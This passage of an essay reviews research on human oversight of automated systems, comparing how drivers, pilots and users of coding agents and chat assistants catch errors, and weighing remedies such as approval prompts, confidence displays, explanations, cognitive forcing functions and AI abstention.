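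Watching an agent work is not always practical. Most turns lasted less than a minute, but the longest 0.1% had grown to more than 45 minutes by January 2026. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed reported scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. That user is like the driver of a partly automated car who plays a game until the car beeps.

### Approval prompts and takeover requests

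Both signals hand a decision to a person, but they differ in almost every other respect.

| | Takeover request | Approval prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Who detects the problem | The car | The user, because the prompt appears for a type of action whether or not anything is wrong |
| How often it comes | Rarely, if the automation works well | Dozens or hundreds of times a day for some developers |
| Time to respond | Seconds | As long as the user wants |
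| What the person can inspect | The road, and any display of the car's limits | The command, and usually the files and earlier steps |
| If the person does nothing | The car may crash | The agent waits |
| Whether the action can be undone | Not after a collision | Often, if someone discovers the mistake |

An approval prompt is safer for someone who is not paying attention, because the agent waits for her. But the prompt is a weak sign of danger. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, only 0.1% of approval prompts concern a real danger, compared with about 9% of alarms in the earlier collision warning example. Research on false alarms suggests that people will stop taking such a signal seriously.

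They may have good reason to. A user who catches dangerous commands as often as Anthropic's testers did would have to review about

1 ÷ (0.001 × 0.136) ≈ 7,400

prompts to stop one of them. At five seconds each, that takes around ten hours. It is time well spent if the command would have wiped a company's database, and wasted if it would have deleted a temporary file. The prompts look much the same in both cases.

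Most mistakes by agents can probably be corrected. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But if irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. Someone also has to notice a reversible mistake before it can be reversed, and the silent errors in Dissanayake's experiment would have gone into the finished program.

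An agent's question to its user is the closest equivalent to a car's takeover request. On the most complex tasks, Anthropic's coding agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Such a question suggests that the agent is uncertain, so it is more informative than a routine prompt. But users get no such warning when the agent is confidently wrong, just as drivers get no takeover request for a pedestrian the car hasn't detected.

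Users who can't rely on such questions have to look for problems themselves. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Operator, an early agent that worked in a web browser, let people take control of the browser at any time. Like being able to grab the steering wheel, this helps only people who notice a reason to take over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch errors by reviewing an agent's finished work, and so need to supervise it while it runs. But a record of every step may not be enough. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends organising the record by the user's goals, so that users can see when the agent is departing from what they asked for.

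### Which driving findings hold for agents?

The main finding does. People miss many failures that no signal announces, whether they are supervising a car or an agent.

| Study | What people supervised | Planted failure | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Waard and colleagues | A car on an automated highway | Speed control failed once | Half of 20 drivers |
| Wang and colleagues | A partly automated car | Six hazards the car did not detect | 85% |
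| Dissanayake and colleagues | A coding agent | Two errors that passed the checks | 39% |
| Anthropic | A coding agent that asked permission | One dangerous command | 14% |

The lower rates for agents do not show that programmers are more complacent than drivers, because the conditions also differed. Wang's drivers had hazards on the road ahead, whereas Dissanayake's participants had to work out which test would expose an error. Anthropic's testers had the evidence on the screen but had nothing of their own at risk.

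Overconfidence also appears in both settings. The Macquarie experiment compared people with and without automation, and found that automation made them feel more aware. Dissanayake's participants were confident about code that contained errors, but all of them used an agent, so they might have been just as confident about faulty code they had written themselves.

There is some evidence that a run of uneventful steps makes people less careful with agents, as it does with other automated systems. The falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers and the result after an intervening correct task both suggest this, though both comparisons have weaknesses.

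Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment by He and colleagues with AI agents. If the result carries over, which is plausible, people will watch an agent less when it reliably asks for help when unsure, and they will be more likely to miss the mistakes it makes when it is sure.

The same is true of overlays that show what a car has detected and where it is going. Agents can already display their plans and the files they have read. If people react as Wang's drivers did, displaying the plan will raise their trust, and displaying what the agent has read or overlooked will improve their awareness more. No one has measured how long a user needs to understand an agent's work after leaving it alone for 45 minutes. Drivers needed 7 to 20 seconds to understand the traffic around them, but they could see the whole scene at once.

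More evidence from everyday work would help, because most writing on human oversight of AI is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Users' own accounts are also hard to interpret. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, people who had experienced a type of failure rated it as easier to notice than did people who only thought it plausible. They may have learned what to look for, but users who missed a failure, like drivers who pass a sign without noticing it, could not have reported it.

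## Do the remedies tested on drivers and pilots work for AI advice?

AI researchers have tried versions of most remedies human-factors researchers developed for cockpits and cars. A remedy can easily make people follow wrong advice less often by making them distrust all advice. A good remedy must therefore improve discrimination, by reducing adherence to wrong advice more than it reduces adherence to correct advice. Few studies of pilots and drivers measured adherence to both kinds of advice, and some tested only correct advice.

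### Describing the situation instead of giving an order

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail call for almost opposite responses, so a pilot who misjudges where the ice is can cause a stall. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested a status display, which described the icing, and a command display, which showed the pilot how to respond. Nine pilots had the status display, nine had the command display and nine had neither. Each flew 20 simulated approaches.

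The stall rate was 30% without an aid, 18% when the aid was right and 89% when it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same however reliable the aid was, it would neither help nor harm overall when

18r + 89(1 − r) = 30,

where r is the share of occasions on which it is right. That gives r = 83%. An aid that was right 95% of the time would cut stalls to about 22%, but one that was right 80% of the time would raise them to 32%.

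Wrong information did more harm with the command display than with the status display. This suggested that designers should describe the situation and leave the decision to the pilot. But McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, did not find this difference when they tested 30 instructor pilots. A status display may be no safer, because it also contains a conclusion. A pilot who believes a false report of ice on the tail will carry out the wrong procedure without being told to.

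The nearest equivalent in AI is to show people the evidence as well as the answer. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren et al., 2026), 208 people assessed eight claims, including that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI system gave a verdict on each claim and was wrong about half of them. Participants could open two evidence documents beside the verdict, then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research.

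Participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, a gap of 37.7 points. In Shaw and Nave's laboratory experiment, where people had only the assistant's answer and explanation, the gap was 12.9 points. The gap may have been larger here partly because the verdicts were easy to check. Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources.

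However, everyone in this experiment had the evidence, so the results cannot show how well they would have done without it. The researchers had also told them that the documents were reasonably reliable. Participants still rejected more than a quarter of the correct verdicts, and they could choose "more research" without having to do any. Outside an experiment, that research would take time.

An assistant could also withhold its verdict. *Who Does What* (2026), an analysis of the roles people give language models in decisions, describes designs in which the model asks guiding questions or only hints at an answer. It warns that the model may break a problem down differently from a human expert and so lead to a different result. Like a status display, a list of questions can also mislead by leaving out something important.

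### Showing how sure the machine is

Someone who knows only that an aid is right 80% of the time cannot tell which fifth of its advice to reject. A confidence display can help with this. Suppose half of a navigation device's directions come with high confidence and are right 95% of the time, while the other half come with low confidence and are right 65% of the time. A driver who would choose correctly 75% of the time by herself gets 80% of junctions right if she always follows the device. If she follows only its confident directions, she gets

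0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 85%.

She defers to the device 59% of the time when it is right and only 13% of the time when it is wrong. She therefore discriminates well between right and wrong directions, even though she has not become any better at checking them.

McGuirl and Sarter tested this idea with an aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice. Fifteen pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while another 15 saw continual updates on its confidence. Each pilot flew 28 approaches. The second group had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, which suggests that the display helped them recover from errors. Stall counts alone do not measure how much correct advice the pilots rejected.

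Two simulator studies of automated cars had less clear results, according to *Driver adherence to recommendations from support systems* (Thill, Riveiro and colleagues, 2018). Beller and colleagues found that information about the car's confidence raised drivers' trust and awareness of the situation. In Helldin and colleagues' study, which simulated driving in snow, people who could see how confident the car was took over faster when necessary but spent less time looking at the road ahead.

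Looking away is efficient as long as the display is right. It becomes dangerous when the display shows high confidence but the car is wrong, as would happen with a pedestrian the car has not detected. With the display, the driver relies on the car's estimate of its own reliability instead of on its steering.

AI users respond to confidence scores too, even when the scores are unrelated to accuracy. Warren and colleagues showed a percentage certainty with each AI verdict, and people used 62.6% of the verdicts with a certainty above 50% and 46.5% of those below it. The researchers had chosen the claims so that the AI was wrong equally often at high and low certainty, so this 16-point difference did not help people spot mistakes. Accurate scores would probably have helped them tell correct verdicts from incorrect ones, while misleading scores would probably have made them worse at it.

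Wording can have some of the same effect. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people looking up information over-relied less when the AI expressed uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but...". However, hedges help people tell good advice from bad only if they appear mostly on wrong answers. If an assistant hedges everything, people will learn to ignore the hedges, as they would a collision alarm that sounds on an empty road, or to discount good answers along with bad ones. The models Okumura tested had the opposite fault and usually left out an important caveat when asked for practical advice.

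### Giving reasons

Drivers follow advice more readily when it comes with a reason. Thill and colleagues had 123 people drive for about ten minutes in a real Volvo surrounded by screens. A simulated head-up display recommended directions and, for most drivers, ways to save fuel, such as changing gear or letting the car coast. The basic versions of the two systems showed only an icon, while the informative versions added a short line of text explaining the recommendation.

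Drivers given fuel-saving advice changed gear at lower engine speeds, and at even lower speeds when the advice included reasons. They also followed navigation advice more when it included reasons. The reasons may not explain the whole effect, because the versions that included them also gave drivers one to three stars for how quickly they responded.

All the advice was accurate, so the experiment measured whether drivers followed good advice but not whether they rejected bad advice. At two points, the navigation system correctly contradicted the road signs because its route avoided a traffic jam or an accident. Drivers in the simulator therefore did better if they trusted a good explanation over a sign. On a real road, the same habit could take a driver past a no-entry sign if the device gave a plausible but outdated reason.

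As a side effect, drivers who got reasons from their navigation system but not from their fuel-saving system drove less economically than others with fuel-saving advice. Thill and colleagues suggest that drivers judged the two systems as one. Text on a windscreen also takes time to read, and the researchers note that drivers in several studies preferred symbols.

Explanations from AI have helped less than hoped. Kim and colleagues found that an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, but also made people rely more on wrong answers. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, explanations made people follow more advice without clearly improving their ability to tell good advice from bad. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance but explanations did not improve it further.

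Warren and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation. One gave reasons for the verdict, and the other described which parts of the evidence made the AI more or less certain.

| What participants saw with the evidence | Correct verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Discrimination | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points | 57% |
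| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points | 55% |

The differences in reliance were not statistically significant, but people given an explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence. Reading the machine's summary instead of the documents is automation bias in the original sense, although here it did not measurably increase errors and may even have saved time. Skipping the documents would matter more if the summary left out the one that contradicted the verdict.

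Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on an AI's wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or the answer came with sources. One self-contradictory answer included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so users can't count on finding one.

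Sources take more work to use, but they let users check an answer against something outside it. In interviews that Kim and colleagues held before their experiment, people gave the right answer on 11 occasions when ChatGPT was wrong, and on seven of these they had checked sources. But on four of the 30 occasions when people checked sources, they agreed with a wrong answer.

### Letting people see the machine fail

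The engineering students in Manzey's study accepted fewer wrong diagnoses (5% instead of 20%) if they had seen the aid fail. If they still accepted nearly all the correct ones, their discrimination between correct and wrong diagnoses rose by about 16 points, and the main drawback was the extra time they spent checking.

Chat users may need this training more than drivers do, because they discover so few errors by themselves. If an assistant is wrong 2% of the time and a user discovers one error in ten, she will on average need

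1 ÷ (0.02 × 0.1) = 500

answers to find her first mistake. A trainer could show her one in five minutes.

The evidence from AI is encouraging but does not isolate the effect of training. Dissanayake's participants fixed more silent errors after they saw how their first programs had performed, but they had also had more practice by then. Repeated failures made Jones and colleagues' students better at rejecting wrong answers, but apparently also less willing to accept correct ones.

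Seeing one example of an error may also mislead users if the assistant's errors are concentrated in particular subjects. A user who has seen it invent a court case may start checking its legal citations but still trust its arithmetic. Descriptions of where an AI tends to fail, like those Cabrera and colleagues tested, are more promising, but someone has to write them and update them whenever a new model makes different mistakes.

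### Deciding first, or waiting

Drivers can decide which way to go before their device gives a direction, as the student ambulance drivers could after studying their route, but nobody can make them stop and reflect at every junction. Most of the evidence on deciding before seeing the advice therefore comes from studies of AI, where software can make people think before it shows an answer. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions.

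*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) reports the experiment that later work usually cites. Participants looked at meals and tried to replace the highest-carbohydrate ingredient with one similar in flavour. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time suggested answers. Some participants saw the suggestions immediately, with explanations. The others had to either decide first, wait for the suggestion, or ask to see it.

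When the AI was wrong about which ingredient had the most carbohydrate, 64% of people who saw its suggestions immediately accepted the mistake, compared with 48% of those given one of three forcing designs. The share who found the right ingredient was 8% in the first group and 27% in the second. The three designs worked about equally well, so having people decide before seeing the suggestion had no clear advantage over delaying it. People who worked without AI still did better on these meals than either group.

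Yet the forcing designs did not improve people's scores overall. People found the right ingredient 19 points more often on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, which should have raised the total by almost five points. Since the total hardly changed, they must have done about five or six points worse on the meals where the AI was right. They became roughly ten points better at telling good advice from bad, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the extra rejections of good advice cancelled out the benefit.

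On these rough figures, a forcing design would lower accuracy if the AI were right more than about 78% of the time. It could still be worth having if accepting a wrong answer did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

People who said they enjoyed demanding thought benefited more. When the AI was wrong, the share of them who made the best complete choice rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, not a significant change. The people who benefited most liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones. Participants generally found the forcing designs more complex.

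Later experiments suggest that the content of the interruption matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, a second had to say how the result would change if a step were different, a third had to do both, and a fourth had no questions to answer.

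Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not make the task more mentally demanding. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so their preferences again did not match what worked best. Ghosh and colleagues found that asking both kinds of question may be no better than asking one, and could be worse. The finding about assumptions is relevant to agents that show a plan before they start, because a user who finds a false assumption can prevent a series of mistakes.

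However, *Who Does What* cites research in which forcing functions made automation bias worse, and it links their use with physicians to "alert fatigue". People who have to answer a question before every reply may soon click through it, as Anthropic's testers did with approval prompts.

Making people decide first can also make them stubborn. That may be one reason people in Berger and colleagues' datasets, who answered before the AI did, rejected most of its corrections.

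### Declining to answer

A system that withholds low-confidence answers avoids some errors without requiring any effort from the user. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. If it withholds the 20 answers with the lowest confidence, 12 of which are right, then 78 of the remaining 80 are correct, and its reliability rises from 90% to 97.5%. But users lose 12 correct answers to avoid eight wrong ones, and they may be less alert to the two errors that remain.

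Wolczynski and colleagues studied how such a system affects people's willingness to take the rest of its advice. The 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. They answered, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. The AI always gave advice to one group, but twice showed the other group only "No advice available." Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

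| Participants | AI that always advised | AI that sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Did not | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among people with less confidence in their skills was not statistically significant, but the effect differed significantly between the two groups. Confident people who always received advice became less willing to take it over the session. Those whose AI sometimes declined to give advice did not, and they found the advice less of a burden, scoring it 2.1 out of 5 rather than 2.6.

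Wolczynski and colleagues argue that this relief explains the effect, but they estimate that the lower burden accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of a difference of about 15. The groups also differed in that, when one group got no advice, the other got a recommendation to choose a particular option, even if the participant's own choice was just as good. The researchers found no sign that these needless disagreements put people off, but only 115 participants counted as confident.

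The experiment could not measure overreliance because every recommendation was correct. Accepting more recommendations helped people who had started with a poor choice and made no difference to those who had started with a good one. If the AI had sometimes been wrong, the confident participants might also have accepted more of its mistakes.

The AI also declined at random, although participants had been led to believe that it gave advice when that would be useful. If a real system declined when its confidence was low, people would have a better reason to trust its other answers. Its refusals could still annoy them, as Wolczynski and colleagues report from earlier research.

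When an AI system displays "No advice available", the user at least knows that she has to decide for herself, whereas a driver cannot tell whether a silent collision alarm means that the road is clear or that the sensor has missed something.

### What developers ask of their models

Companies can also train the assistant to discourage unhealthy dependence. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company's Claude models should behave. It says they should not encourage reliance that is against a person's real interests, but it accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For instance, someone who wants a working program may not want to learn how to write it. The constitution also says that people's trust in AI should depend on whether the AI deserves it, which is close to calling for good discrimination.

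OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, tells its models to express uncertainty where it matters and to avoid flattering users. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section that discourages emotional reliance on the assistant and behaviour that could isolate users from other people. This addresses a different problem from overreliance on wrong answers, because people who don't rely on an assistant emotionally may still accept its answers without checking a source.

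No published experiment seems to show that either document makes users check more. The closest evidence is Bo and colleagues' comparison of a sycophantic chatbot with a corrective one. It suggests that a model's behaviour can matter, but it did not test either company's rules.

A proper test would randomly assign people to a model trained on such rules or to an otherwise similar model trained without them, and plant the same few errors in both models' answers. The researchers would need to record how often people opened a source and how much correct advice they rejected. Without these measurements, a model that made people doubt everything would look like a success.
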